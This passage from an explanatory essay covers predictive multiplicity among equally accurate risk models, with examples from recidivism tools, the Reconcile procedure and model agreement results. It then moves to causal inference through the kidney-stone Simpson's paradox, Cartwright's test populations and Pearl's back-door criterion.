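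*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to risk scores by counting people whose scores could change by at least a chosen amount. If the model that gives Anna 20% is the baseline, she counts as a conflict when that amount is 10 percentage points but not when it is 15. If a clinic only compares each score with the preventive drug's 15% threshold, the three models don't conflict about her, because all three scores lead the clinic to recommend the drug.

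### Seventy-eight models of reoffending

Marx, Calmon and Ustun found substantial conflicts between models that predict recidivism (a return to crime). Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much less conflict when they studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi uses 43 features, such as education and the age when criminal activity began, to rate inmates as low, medium or high risk. Judges consider these ratings when they decide on parole.

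Singh and Castillo first needed to know who had reoffended, which was hard to tell from returns to prison because courts are slow and some people go back for crimes they committed before their earlier sentence. They worked with researchers from the Catalan Department of Justice to turn the legal rules into an algorithm, and corrected it until its labels matched the researchers' own. It counts people as recidivists if they commit a crime within five years of release and return to prison for it. The resulting data covered 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with a recidivism rate of 39%. They held back the 1,881 releases from 2019, which had a rate of 29%, to test their models.

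The models were points systems. Each unfavourable feature adds a whole number of points or none, and the model predicts recidivism for anyone whose total passes a cut-off. Singh and Castillo built the pool as follows:

1. They ran a search for the most accurate points system ten times, with a different random seed each time.
2. Starting from each result, they looked for models whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher and whose errors fell as evenly as possible across groups defined by age, sex and nationality.
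3. They kept every model that was nearly as even-handed as the best one they found.

This produced 78 models. Two models chosen at random gave the same prediction for a random person in the test set 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people. The points they gave to each feature varied widely, but the models mostly made the same mistakes and disagreed mainly about people close to the cut-off.

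Singh and Castillo also worked out how low the average agreement between pairs of models could possibly be. If r of K models are wrong about someone, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Agreement is lowest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people, which gives a minimum of

1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

Here μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the part of μ after the decimal point. The lender's three models make nine mistakes in total about ten people, so μ and δ are both 0.9 and the minimum average agreement is 40%. Agreement would be that low if each mistake concerned a different person. In the table, more than one model is wrong about some people, and average agreement is 67%. It would be 100% if all three models were wrong about the same three people.

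If 78 models are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the test-set error rate of Singh and Castillo's basic points systems, pairs of models must agree about at least 54% of people on average. The observed agreement was 91%, so a large number of good models need not mean much disagreement.

However, the average combines people on whom all the models agreed with the roughly 30% on whom some disagreed. For that second group, two randomly chosen models disagreed about 30% of the time. The 78 models are also only a sample of the good ones, and Singh and Castillo didn't test whether another acceptable model would reverse a prediction on which all 78 agreed. They suggest that their extra requirements, such as never subtracting points for an unfavourable feature, may have reduced disagreement.

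The result was less reassuring for COMPAS, the American tool that ProPublica investigated. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger collection of models, more than 2 million small decision trees, for a version of the COMPAS data. For 52% of defendants, at least one tree disagreed with the others. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 91%, because one differing prediction is enough to include a person in the 52%.

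### Measuring disagreement about one person

Frohnapfel and colleagues focus mainly on the European Union's AI Act, which regulates high-risk uses of AI in areas such as education and employment. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. Articles 11 and 13 require the companies that provide these systems to report on their performance, including, in some cases, for "specific persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that an overall accuracy figure doesn't meet this requirement, because good models may give conflicting predictions about the same person.

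They propose reporting each person's conflict ratio, which is the share of good models that give the minority prediction. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. In the lender's table, applicants 1 to 5 each have a ratio of one third, and the others have 0. Providers would supply a tool that calculates the ratio for anyone, and the organizations that use the system would send cases with high ratios to a human.

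The Act doesn't mention predictive multiplicity, so this is a proposal for complying with it, not an established duty. The same provisions also refer to groups of persons, so a provider could argue that figures for groups are enough, and would then have to decide which groups to report.

The conflict ratio also depends on how developers generate the competing models. Frohnapfel and colleagues simulated data in which the features were useless for predicting the outcome in half the cases, so good models' predictions should split evenly on those. When they trained 10,000 models on the same records, varying only the settings and random seeds, they found far too little conflict. They came much closer to the expected amount with just 200 models, each trained on a different random sample of the records.

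Another weakness is that the ratio ignores how far apart the scores are. With a cut-off of 50%, scores of 49% and 51% conflict, but scores of 51% and 99% agree. Banerjee and colleagues use the scores themselves to measure consistency:

consistency = |average score − 0.5| − average local change.

The average local change is how much each model's score moves, on average, when the person's features change slightly. Suppose three models give a person scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The average score is 0.7, which is 0.2 above the cut-off of 0.5. If slight changes move each score by 0.05 on average, the consistency is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. Cases below a chosen level of consistency go to a human reviewer. For Anna's drug, it would make more sense to measure the distance from the 15% threshold than from 50%.

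Banerjee and colleagues tested this on several tasks, including judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. With a single model, about 40% of the wrong answers went unreviewed. Averaging three models reduced this to about 25%, and averaging all 100 to about 15%. Measuring agreement can't detect an error that every model makes with confidence. The remaining mistakes are of this kind, like the one about applicant 10 in the lender's table, where all three models agree and are wrong.

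### Would more data end the disagreement?

Some disagreement comes from small samples. Suppose the true rate among people who smoke and run is 20%, and two developers each collect records on 20 of them. Their estimates will differ by about 10 percentage points on average. With 2,000 people each, the average difference falls to about 1 point.

Using more accurate models can also reduce disagreement. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical prediction, reports that when more flexible models were more accurate, they also disagreed less.

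Other disagreements would remain however much data there was. A model that uses only smoking will converge on 30% for Anna, and one that uses only running will converge on 5%. More records make both figures more precise but don't bring them closer together. A restrictive type of model can also stay wrong about a small group. If running protects smokers much more than it protects other people, logistic regression with one term for each habit will keep overestimating the risk of smokers who run, even when there is enough data on that group to reveal the error.

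Models can make opposite yes-or-no predictions about the same person even when their scores almost match the true probabilities. If half of the people with certain features have the outcome, good models with enough data will all give those people scores close to 50%. With a cut-off of 50%, tiny differences will still put some scores above it and others below. More records with the same features won't help, though a new feature might.

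Developers can get some idea of which kind of disagreement they have by training their models on a quarter of the records, then half, then all of them. If the disagreement about someone shrinks steadily, more data will probably reduce it further. If it levels off, they should look at the features, the type of model and the cut-off instead.

### Choosing a model instead of a class

In the classic reference class problem, Anna chooses between the rate for smokers and the rate for runners. A developer who chooses between models is also choosing how to group her. A points system treats everyone with the same total alike, so giving more points for smoking and fewer for age changes which people she is grouped with. But nobody has to name these groups, and if the model is complicated, it's possible that nobody knows what they are.

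This disagreement also differs from the one between the smokers' rate and the runners' rate, which are both correct for their own groups. If two models use exactly the same features and give Anna 20% and 30%, at least one of them is wrong about the long-run rate among people with those features, although the records may not show which.

Hájek's view that every probability depends on a condition therefore explains only part of predictive multiplicity. It explains why models that use different features can disagree, because each score is conditional on the features its model uses. For models with the same features, the condition would have to include the model itself, which is close to Höltgen's account of probabilities as the outputs of prediction methods. Both scores would then be legitimate, but Anna would have no reason to prefer either.

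Cheng's proposal that courts choose the class whose statistical model does better doesn't help much here either, because the models in a Rashomon set are by definition nearly equal in accuracy. Choosing between them requires another reason. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) instead edit the models' predictions until they largely agree.

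### Is it arbitrary to use just one?

Suppose the lender uses model A and refuses applicant 2, who would have repaid the loan. Model C is just as accurate and would have approved her. The lender can't justify the refusal by saying that A is more accurate, and nothing about the applicant explains why the lender chose A. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) compares this kind of choice to a coin flip by the developer.

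One could reply that the lender has to use some model, and they all make mistakes. C would approve applicant 2 but wrongly refuse applicant 4. If the lender chooses A without knowing who will benefit and applies it to everyone, the lender hasn't singled anybody out. Applicants with the same features get the same decision, which wouldn't be true if the lender picked a model at random for each person.

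This is a good reply to the complaint that the lender chose one model from many, but it doesn't show that any accurate model is acceptable, because equally accurate models can differ in other ways that matter. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) notes that they often differ substantially in fairness, and discusses a proposal to read American discrimination law as requiring companies to search for equally accurate but less discriminatory models.

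An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with a model made of many decision trees. On the Catalan test set, that model and the basic points systems had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages of recidivists and non-recidivists classified correctly), at 70.7% and 70.0%. But the largest gap between groups' false positive rates was 11.4 percentage points for the tree model and 2.5 for the points systems. The tree model's accuracy couldn't justify its larger gap.

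The reply also assumes that each lender chooses its model separately. If every lender used model A, applicant 2 couldn't get a loan anywhere, even though model C would approve her. Disagreement between models protects people from being rejected everywhere because of a single mistake. *Systemizing Multiplicity* treats the risk of the same person being rejected everywhere as a separate concern, called outcome homogenization.

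An institution can also let the disagreement affect its decision. Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any model in the pool produces, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This wrongly labelled 28% of non-recidivists in the test set as likely to reoffend, compared with 43% for the basic points systems. But it missed 31% of recidivists, more than the points systems' 17%, though RisCanvi itself missed 84%.

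Singh and Castillo argue that this drawback is acceptable for punitive decisions, where an inmate suffers if the score is too high. The policy would make less sense for Anna's drug. If one model put her risk at 10% and the rest put it near 30%, using the lowest score would deny her a treatment she probably needs.

Whether an arbitrary difference in scores affects anyone also depends on who makes the decision. Lee and colleagues randomly chose which of their two models' scores admissions officers saw for each applicant. Among the 14,305 applicants with conflicting scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. But the uncertainty in the estimate allows for an increase of up to about 1 point, a quarter of these applicants' admission rate of about 4%. The officers also read the applications themselves and could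 disregard the score, which a fully automated system can't do.

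## Can data settle a disagreement between models?

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that making many predictions reduces the reference class problem. They distinguish the individual problem, which concerns one person's probability, from the problem at scale, which arises when two models fit the same data equally well but often make very different predictions. For example, if a hospital uses readmission scores to decide which patients get home visits from a nurse, two equally accurate models based on different reference classes could send nurses to very different people. Roth and Tolbert think statistics can't solve the individual problem but can nearly eliminate the problem at scale. If two models disagree about many people, those people's outcomes will show that at least one of the models is wrong.

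### Checking a model against many classes

Anyone with enough records can compare a model's average prediction for a large class with the observed rate in that class, even though nobody can observe Anna's individual probability. Roth and Tolbert call a model ε-consistent with a class if the two differ by at most ε (epsilon), a margin chosen in advance. Suppose a model's predictions for smokers average 22%, and 30% of smokers have the event. The model is consistent with that class at a margin of 10 percentage points but not at a margin of 5. True individual probabilities would be consistent with every class, so a model that fails on one large class must be wrong about some people in that class.

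The Brier score provides another test because, over a whole population, it is lowest for a model that gives everyone their true probability. If enough new records show that one model has a higher Brier score than another, the model with the higher score doesn't give everyone their true probability, and the other model may not either.

Multicalibration requires consistency with every class in a chosen collection, and the classes may overlap. In symbols, a model is multicalibrated if

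|average prediction in S − observed rate in S| ≤ ε for every class S in the collection.

A class can also depend on the model's own scores. If the collection includes a class such as "women with a score of 0.4" for every group and score, multicalibration also covers calibration within groups.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to prevent a kind of discrimination that ordinary calibration allows. A lender could give everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The scores would be calibrated for the community but harm the members who were likely to repay. If the recorded features identify those members, and the collection includes them as a class, a multicalibrated model must give them the right score on average.

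The collection can't include every possible class, since some groups are identifiable only once the outcomes are known. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore use classes that are large enough to measure and that a limited computation can identify from the recorded features, such as every class defined by four features joined with "and". Salmon's test for a homogeneous class set no such limits on data or computing. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can adjust any existing model to be multicalibrated for such a collection without increasing its squared error. The number of records needed grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, so it only doubles when the collection grows from a thousand classes to a million.

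Even so, many different models can be multicalibrated for the same collection. Suppose the collection contains only men and women, and the rates in the earlier table are true long-run rates. For the 100 people with a score of 0.4, a constant model predicts 0.4 for all of them, while an age model predicts 0.2 for people under 30 and 0.6 for everyone else. Both models' predictions average 0.4 for men and for women, which matches the observed rates, but the two models differ by 0.2 for every person, so the reference class problem arises for all 100 people.

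### The Reconcile procedure

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, developed a procedure called Reconcile for resolving such disagreements. The user chooses ε, which is now the largest difference between two predictions that still counts as agreement, and α (alpha), the share of people about whom the user will tolerate disagreement. The procedure then works as follows:

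1. Find everyone for whom the two models' predictions differ by more than ε. Stop if these people make up less than a share α of the population.
2. Split them into two groups according to which model gives the higher prediction.
3. Measure the observed rate in each group, and calculate how far each model's average prediction is from it.
4. For each model and group, multiply the group's share of the population by the square of this gap. Take the combination with the largest result, and shift that model's predictions for the whole group so that their average matches the observed rate.
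5. Return to step 1.

Suppose a low model gives 10% of people a prediction of 0.2, a high model gives the same people 0.6, and the models agree about everyone else. Half of these people have the outcome. The low model is off by 0.3 and the high model by 0.1, so Reconcile raises the low model's predictions to 0.5, which lowers that model's Brier score by 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. The models' predictions for these people now differ by 0.1. If ε is 0.2, Reconcile stops. If ε is 0.05 and α is 5%, it also lowers the high model's predictions to 0.5, which lowers that model's Brier score by 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001.

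In general, if predictions for a group are too low by an average of Δ (delta), adding Δ to each one lowers the Brier score by μΔ², where μ (mu) is the group's share of the population. The addition changes the squared error of a prediction f by 2Δ(f − y) + Δ², where y is the person's outcome. Across the group, f − y averages −Δ, so the average change is −2Δ² + Δ², or −Δ². Only a share μ of the population is affected, so the overall score falls by μΔ².

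Nobody has to choose a reference class in advance, because the groups on which two models disagree can serve as reference classes. If the models' average predictions for a group differ by more than ε, at least one must be more than ε/2 away from the observed rate. For example, the constant model and the age model disagree by age, which the original collection of classes left out. The constant model's predictions are higher for people under 30, whose observed rate is 20%, so Reconcile lowers those predictions to 0.2. Its predictions are lower for everyone else, whose observed rate is 60%, so Reconcile raises those to 0.6. The two models are now identical, and the constant model's Brier score has fallen from 0.24 to 0.20.

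### Why the procedure has to stop

If the models' starting Brier scores are B₁ and B₂, Roth and colleagues prove that:

- Reconcile stops after at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) rounds;
- each round lowers the corrected model's Brier score by at least αε²/16;
- at the end, the models differ by more than ε for less than a share α of people.

While the procedure is running, the models disagree about at least a share α of people, so the larger of the two groups contains at least α/2. In that group, at least one model is wrong by ε/2 or more. Correcting it would lower its Brier score by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)², which is αε²/8. Reconcile rounds its corrections, which may reduce this improvement by up to half. Since a Brier score can't fall below 0, the procedure can run for only a limited number of rounds.

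The number of records required doesn't depend on how many features the models use. Roth and colleagues say that the result would be the same even if the data included the position of every molecule in a person's body. Reconcile estimates rates only for large groups, never for an exact profile.

Roth and Tolbert give an example with two models whose Brier scores are at most 0.1. They give figures of 800 rounds and about 34,000 records for making the models agree within 0.05 about 95% of people, with 95% confidence. These figures leave out constant factors. With the constants included, the limit on rounds is 25,600. The explicit formula in the 2023 paper requires about a billion records, even for the weaker guarantee that the models disagree about no more than 10% of people. Constants don't explain the whole difference, because the formula comes from an analysis that uses data less efficiently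 than the one behind the 34,000 estimate, but 34,000 records may still not be enough.

In practice, Reconcile usually needs far fewer rounds than the theorem allows. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models trained on five public datasets, including COMPAS. The models in each pair had similar accuracy, but their predictions differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of people. Every run finished within seven rounds, although the theorem allowed between 344 and 5,256. On test records that the procedure hadn't used, disagreement nearly always fell to zero. But only differences above 0.2 counted as disagreement, so two models could still give Anna 20% and 30%.

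Roth and colleagues explain that these results are compatible with the large sets of equally accurate models that other researchers have found, because those researchers considered only one type of model at a time, such as small decision trees. A corrected model usually no longer belongs to the original type. If Reconcile corrected one of the Catalan points systems, for example, prison staff could no longer calculate a score just by adding up points. They would also need the other model's prediction to know whether a correction applied.

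### Models that agree and are wrong

After reconciliation, the constant model and the age model both give men and women under 30 a score of 0.2, although the rate is 8% for the men and 32% for the women. Reconcile can't detect these errors because the models no longer disagree. Someone could reveal them by building a third model that uses both age and sex.

Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees the models will agree but not that they will be correct. Each correction reduces error, but the corrections end when the models agree, which may be long before they reach the true probabilities. The data may not determine what those probabilities are. For example, if it rains on half of all days, you can't tell from a record of dates and rain whether the probability was 1/2 every day or 1 on some days and 0 on the others.

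The scores that models agree on after being reconciled can also depend on the models used at the start. Two hospitals could each reconcile a different pair of models and end up with different scores for the same patients. If they shared their data, they could reconcile again, but the result might depend on the order in which they reconciled the models. When Behzad and colleagues reconciled a set of models of people's incomes one after another, the final squared error was 0.146 in one order and 0.155 in another.

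### The people who remain

Roth and colleagues consider an objection from a man called Kasey. Suppose two reconciled models agree to within one percentage point about 99% of people, but Kasey is in the other 1%. The agreement about everyone else gives him no reason to accept either of his scores. They reply that people like Kasey are few enough for an institution to treat them differently. It could send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever score favours them. This is a reasonable policy for the institution, but it doesn't determine which probability is right for Kasey.

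Anna could easily be in the same position. People who smoke and run make up 0.2% of her records. If two models disagree only about them and α is 5%, Reconcile stops immediately and leaves her with scores of 20% and 30%. Lowering α to 0.1% would bring her group into the procedure, but someone would still have to measure the group's rate. A precise estimate would require about 1,500 members, which would mean collecting about 750,000 records.

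The guarantee is fairly weak even for large classes. For a class that makes up a share μ of the population, the reconciled models' average predictions can differ by as much as α/μ + ε. If α and ε are both 0.05, the limit is 30 percentage points for smokers, who are a fifth of Anna's population.

A minority can still benefit from reconciliation if one of the models already predicts well for it. Behzad and colleagues replaced one model's predictions for a racial minority with random numbers and then reconciled it with an intact model. Afterwards, the damaged model was almost as accurate for the minority as the intact one. They also prove that a group will benefit in this way, but only if its share of the population is at least √(4ε + 3α). With their experimental settings of ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, that minimum is 97%, so the experiment supports the claim that minorities benefit much better than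 the theorem does.

### Similar scores and opposite decisions

Two models that put Anna's risk at 14% and 16% agree to within 5 percentage points, but only the second puts her above the 15% threshold for taking the preventive drug. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) shows that models that nearly agree can still lead to different decisions for a large share of a population, and that Reconcile can make a model's decisions worse while improving its Brier score.

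One of their examples has two equally common kinds of patient, one always healthy and the other always ill. A hospital treats anyone with a predicted probability of illness above 0.5. With particular numbers filled in, the predictions are:

| Model | Healthy patients | Ill patients | Brier score | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 100% |
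| Model 1 after Reconcile | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 100% |

Model 2 gives the higher prediction for everyone, so with ε at 0.1, Reconcile puts the whole population in a single group. Half the patients are ill, which matches Model 2's average of 0.5 but not Model 1's average of 0.3. Reconcile therefore raises all of Model 1's predictions by 0.2. Model 1's original predictions led to nobody being treated, which was right only for the healthy patients. After the correction, every healthy patient is treated and no ill patient is. The example is artificial, since both models rank the patients backwards, but it shows that a better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions.

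Du and colleagues propose a procedure called ReDCal, which also checks each model's predictions among the people it would treat and among those it wouldn't. In the example, the models give 0.6 to the patients they would treat, none of whom is ill, so this check would lower those predictions to 0 and raise the ill patients' predictions from 0.4 to 1. ReDCal produces models that recommend the same action for almost everyone, but someone must first specify the possible decisions and the loss from each. A hospital that later used the same predictions for a different treatment would have to check them again.

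### One population, one outcome and new records

Reconcile assumes that the people comparing the models agree on the data or on how to collect it. In the Californian comparison of heart-risk equations, for example, a correction based on everyone could favour PREVENT, while one based only on people who took no statins could favour the older equations. Which population to use depends on the decision being made, so the records can't settle it.

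The models must also predict the same outcome. A model of rearrest and a model of return to prison may give someone very different scores, and both scores may be right.

The sample also has to represent the population. Suppose people over 80 make up 1% of a hospital's sample but 10% of its patients. Two models could disagree about every patient over 80 and still pass a test that allows disagreement on up to 2% of the sample.

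Finally, the procedure needs records that neither model was trained on, because a model that has memorized its training records will seem to make no errors on them. Collecting new records can be slow. To test predictions of ten-year heart disease risk, researchers have to follow patients for ten years, and treatment may change in the meantime.

One set of new records can at least serve for many disputes. Roth and colleagues propose attaching a fixed sample to a model and letting anyone challenge the model by naming a class. If the class is large enough and the model's average prediction for it is clearly wrong, the owner corrects the model. Otherwise the owner rejects the challenge. With statistical methods for safely reusing data, the number of challenges the sample can handle grows exponentially with its size. Only a limited number can succeed, because each success lowers the model's Brier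 score.

### Bringing many models into agreement

Haghighat and colleagues extended reconciliation to 25 models at a time. On each of four datasets, including COMPAS, they repeatedly corrected the less accurate model in each of the pairs that disagreed most. They kept a correction only if it improved the Brier score on held-back records. Averaged across all pairs of models, the share of people whose predictions differed by more than 0.05 fell by 90.5% to 99.8%, depending on the dataset. The accuracy of the models' average prediction changed little, by between -0.7% and +2.6%.

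Some of this agreement didn't come from the outcomes. The method can move a model partly towards the observed rate and partly towards the original average of all 25 models, and moving towards that average brings the models together even if the average is wrong.

Haghighat and colleagues added a step called local patching to deal with errors that all the models share. For each person, it finds the most similar people in the held-back records and shifts a model's prediction if its predictions for those people were mostly too high or mostly too low. This requires choosing a small reference class around each person, which brings back the conflict between narrowness and precision. Haghighat and colleagues used five neighbours and suggest that this was probably too few. On its own, local patching reduced accuracy on all four datasets.

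Combining local patching with reconciliation reduced the average gap between the prediction for a person and their neighbours' outcomes by 6% to 14%. But this measure favours extreme predictions. If 30% of someone's neighbours have the outcome, a prediction of 30% has an average gap of 0.42, while a prediction of 0% has an average gap of 0.30. The reduction is therefore weak evidence that the combined method corrected shared errors.

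### Agreement by anchoring

Models may also agree without anyone reconciling them. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, study developers who train models separately on different samples from the same population. They compare the two models with an anchor, a hypothetical model that averages their predictions. If D is the average squared difference between the models' predictions, then

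D = 2(B₁ + B₂ − 2B₃),

where B₁ and B₂ are the models' Brier scores and B₃ is the anchor's. For example, suppose half of a population has the outcome, and one model gives everyone 0.2 while the other gives everyone 0.6. Their Brier scores are 0.34 and 0.26, and the anchor, which gives everyone 0.4, scores 0.26. D is then 2(0.60 − 0.52) = 0.16, which is the square of the 0.4 difference between the predictions.

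The formula implies that two models can differ greatly only if averaging them would noticeably reduce error. Suppose each developer has found nearly the best possible neural network of a certain size. A network twice that size can calculate the average of both. If doubling the size would hardly reduce the lowest possible error, averaging can't help much either, so the two networks must be similar. More precisely, D is at most four times the reduction in error from doubling the size, plus a small allowance for imperfect training.

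Eaton and colleagues prove similar results for stacking, which combines many separately trained models, and for decision trees that predict quantities, where doubling the depth replaces doubling the size. Gradient boosting builds a model by adding small models one at a time to correct the remaining errors. Its limit on D shrinks in proportion to the number of steps, again with an allowance for imperfect training.

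Developers can estimate the improvement by training larger models and testing them on held-back records. If doubling the size lowers the best Brier score by 0.001, D is at most about 0.004, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 6 percentage points. But D is an average over the population, so it could also be 0.004 if two models agree exactly on 99.6% of people and, for the other 0.4%, one predicts 0 and the other predicts 1. That 0.4% is twice the share of people in Anna's records who smoke and run. The result for neural networks also assumes that training finds nearly the best network of a given size, which developers usually can't verify.

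Models can agree in this way even if they are inaccurate. Eaton and colleagues describe a case of stacking in which almost all the available models are useless and one very rare model is perfect. Two developers who each combine a few models will probably both miss the perfect one, and their combined models will then make similar, inaccurate predictions.

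## Which population shows what a treatment does?

Even if every model agreed about Anna's risk, she would still need to know how much the preventive drug would change it. Statisticians define the effect of a treatment with potential outcomes, which are what would happen to a person with the treatment, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both, because Anna either takes the drug or doesn't, so researchers usually estimate an average. The average treatment effect is

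ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E means the average over a population. Suppose that among 1,000 people a drug would prevent the event in 100, cause it in 20 and make no difference to the rest. The drug then lowers the number of events by 80, so the average treatment effect is a reduction of 8 percentage points.

The conditional average treatment effect is the average effect of a treatment among people who share stated characteristics, such as smoking. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) treats differences between these averages as a case of the reference class problem, because the effect researchers predict for a patient depends on how they group her.

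In a randomized trial, treatment is assigned by chance, so the treated and untreated groups have the same mix of people on average. The difference between their outcomes estimates the average treatment effect among the participants. Without randomization, the groups may differ from the start, and any attribute that affects both who gets the treatment and how people fare confounds the comparison. Researchers can adjust for a confounder by comparing treated and untreated people who share it, but they first have to decide which attributes to use.

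### Two treatments for kidney stones

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared several ways of removing kidney stones. They counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%). Percutaneous nephrolithotomy (PCNL), which removes stones through a small puncture, succeeded in 289 of 350 (83%) and cost about half as much. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, reproduces the results by stone size:

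| | Open surgery | PCNL |
|---|---|---|
| Stones under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Stones of 2 cm or more | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

(Glymour prints 235 successes instead of 234 for small stones treated with PCNL, but the total of 289 requires 234.)

Surgery did better for small stones and for large ones, but worse overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses within its parts. The paradox is named after Edward Simpson, for a 1951 paper, but *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) traces the observation to Pearson in 1899 and Yule in 1903.

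The reversal happened because doctors gave the two treatments to different patients. They used PCNL for 76% of the small stones but only 23% of the large ones, and small stones are easier to treat. To compare the treatments fairly, we can ask how each would have done if all 700 patients had received it. Of these patients, 357 had small stones, or 51%, so the adjusted success rates are:

- surgery: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%
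- PCNL: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9%

Surgery is now 5.4 points ahead. The evidence for this is weak, since a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 point in favour of PCNL to 12 points in favour of surgery. The adjustment also assumes that patients with stones in the same size range were otherwise comparable. If doctors chose surgery for the very largest stones, its advantage would be greater than 5.4 points.

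Dividing the patients by stone size is right here because size affected both the choice of treatment and the chance of success. Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics would lead to the same division, but it doesn't mention causes, and in other cases it gives the wrong answer.

### When dividing the data misleads

Exercise lowers the risk of a heart attack partly by lowering cholesterol. Glymour points out that a study of exercise shouldn't adjust for cholesterol as if it were a confounder, because comparing only people with the same cholesterol would leave out part of the benefit.

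The kidney stone counts show how serious this mistake could be. Suppose the same numbers came from a trial that randomly assigned 700 people to one of two exercise programmes. Programme A replaces surgery, and programme B replaces PCNL. "Success" now means staying free of heart disease for 20 years, and the two rows are people with low and high cholesterol after the first year.

Programme A has better results than programme B among people with low cholesterol and among people with high cholesterol. But 270 of the 350 people on B reached low cholesterol, compared with 87 of the 350 on A. Since chance determined who joined which programme, the overall figures give the right comparison. B is better by 83% to 78%, so someone who divided the data by cholesterol would recommend the worse programme.

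The counts are identical in the two examples, so no rule that uses only the counts can give the right answer in both. The difference is that stone size influenced the choice of treatment, whereas the exercise programme influenced cholesterol.

### Cartwright's test populations

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright used this kind of causal knowledge to specify the populations in which to test a causal claim. Her paper *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) begins with a letter from TIAA, a company that insured college teachers. TIAA explained that its customers lived longer on average than those of commercial insurers, but that buying a TIAA policy wouldn't make anyone live longer.

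Cartwright proposes that C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every population whose members are alike in all the other causes of E. In symbols, the test is whether

P(E | C and Kⱼ) > P(E | Kⱼ) for every Kⱼ,

where each Kⱼ is one combination of the other factors that cause or prevent E. These combinations leave out anything that C itself brings about, such as the low cholesterol that results from exercise. In one of Cartwright's examples, smoking causes heart disease, but smokers exercise so much more than other people that they have less heart disease overall. The harm from smoking reappears if we look separately at people who exercise and people who don't.

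Salmon would divide a class by any attribute that changes the rate of the outcome, but Cartwright would divide it only by causes of the outcome. She argues that dividing too finely is as bad as not dividing finely enough. Her example is the graduate school at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men. But in most of its 85 departments, women's chances were about the same as men's, and in some they were better. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most of their applicants.

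This seems to clear Berkeley of discrimination, because applying to a popular department can cause rejection. Cartwright notes that Berkeley would have no defence if the difference disappeared only when researchers grouped applicants by roller-skating ability. An attribute that has no effect on admission can still be correlated with both sex and admission, so that grouping by it hides a real effect of sex.

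The Berkeley case is less simple than Cartwright suggests, though. If being a woman influenced which department someone applied to, then the department was partly an effect of the applicant's sex, and Cartwright's condition would leave it out. Comparing men and women within departments is a good way to test whether admissions staff treated them differently, but the overall rates are a better guide to the total effect of an applicant's sex, including its effect through the choice of department. Researchers therefore have to decide which effect they are asking about before they choose the class.

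Cartwright writes that for explanations based on causal laws, "no reference class problem arises", because the facts determine which factors are causes, regardless of what anyone knows or is interested in. If such facts exist, this answers the metaphysical question for causal claims, but not the epistemological one. To test one cause, a researcher would have to know all the others, and Cartwright accepts that the condition therefore can't serve as a definition of causation. The test populations also quickly become too small to study as the number of other causes grows.

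The requirement that a cause raise the probability of its effect in every population is also strict. Swallowing an acid poison or an alkali poison can kill, but swallowing both may do no harm. Cartwright would say that acid without alkali causes death. If a drug helps most patients but harms those with a rare allergy, the claim that it helps would need a similar qualification.

Someone choosing an action often doesn't know which test population they are in. Cartwright advises them to compare the chances of success with and without the action in each population, then average the differences, weighting each population by its probability. The adjustment for stone size used the same kind of average.

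### Pearl's back-door criterion

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a test that usually requires adjusting for fewer attributes. It starts with a graph that has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For the kidney stone patients, arrows run from stone size to treatment, from stone size to success, and from treatment to success. A back-door path connects the treatment to the outcome but starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment, as in

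treatment ← stone size → success.

Such a path can make a treatment and an outcome go together even if the treatment does nothing. According to Pearl's back-door criterion, researchers can adjust for a set of attributes Z if

1. nothing in Z is an effect of the treatment, and
2. Z blocks every back-door path.

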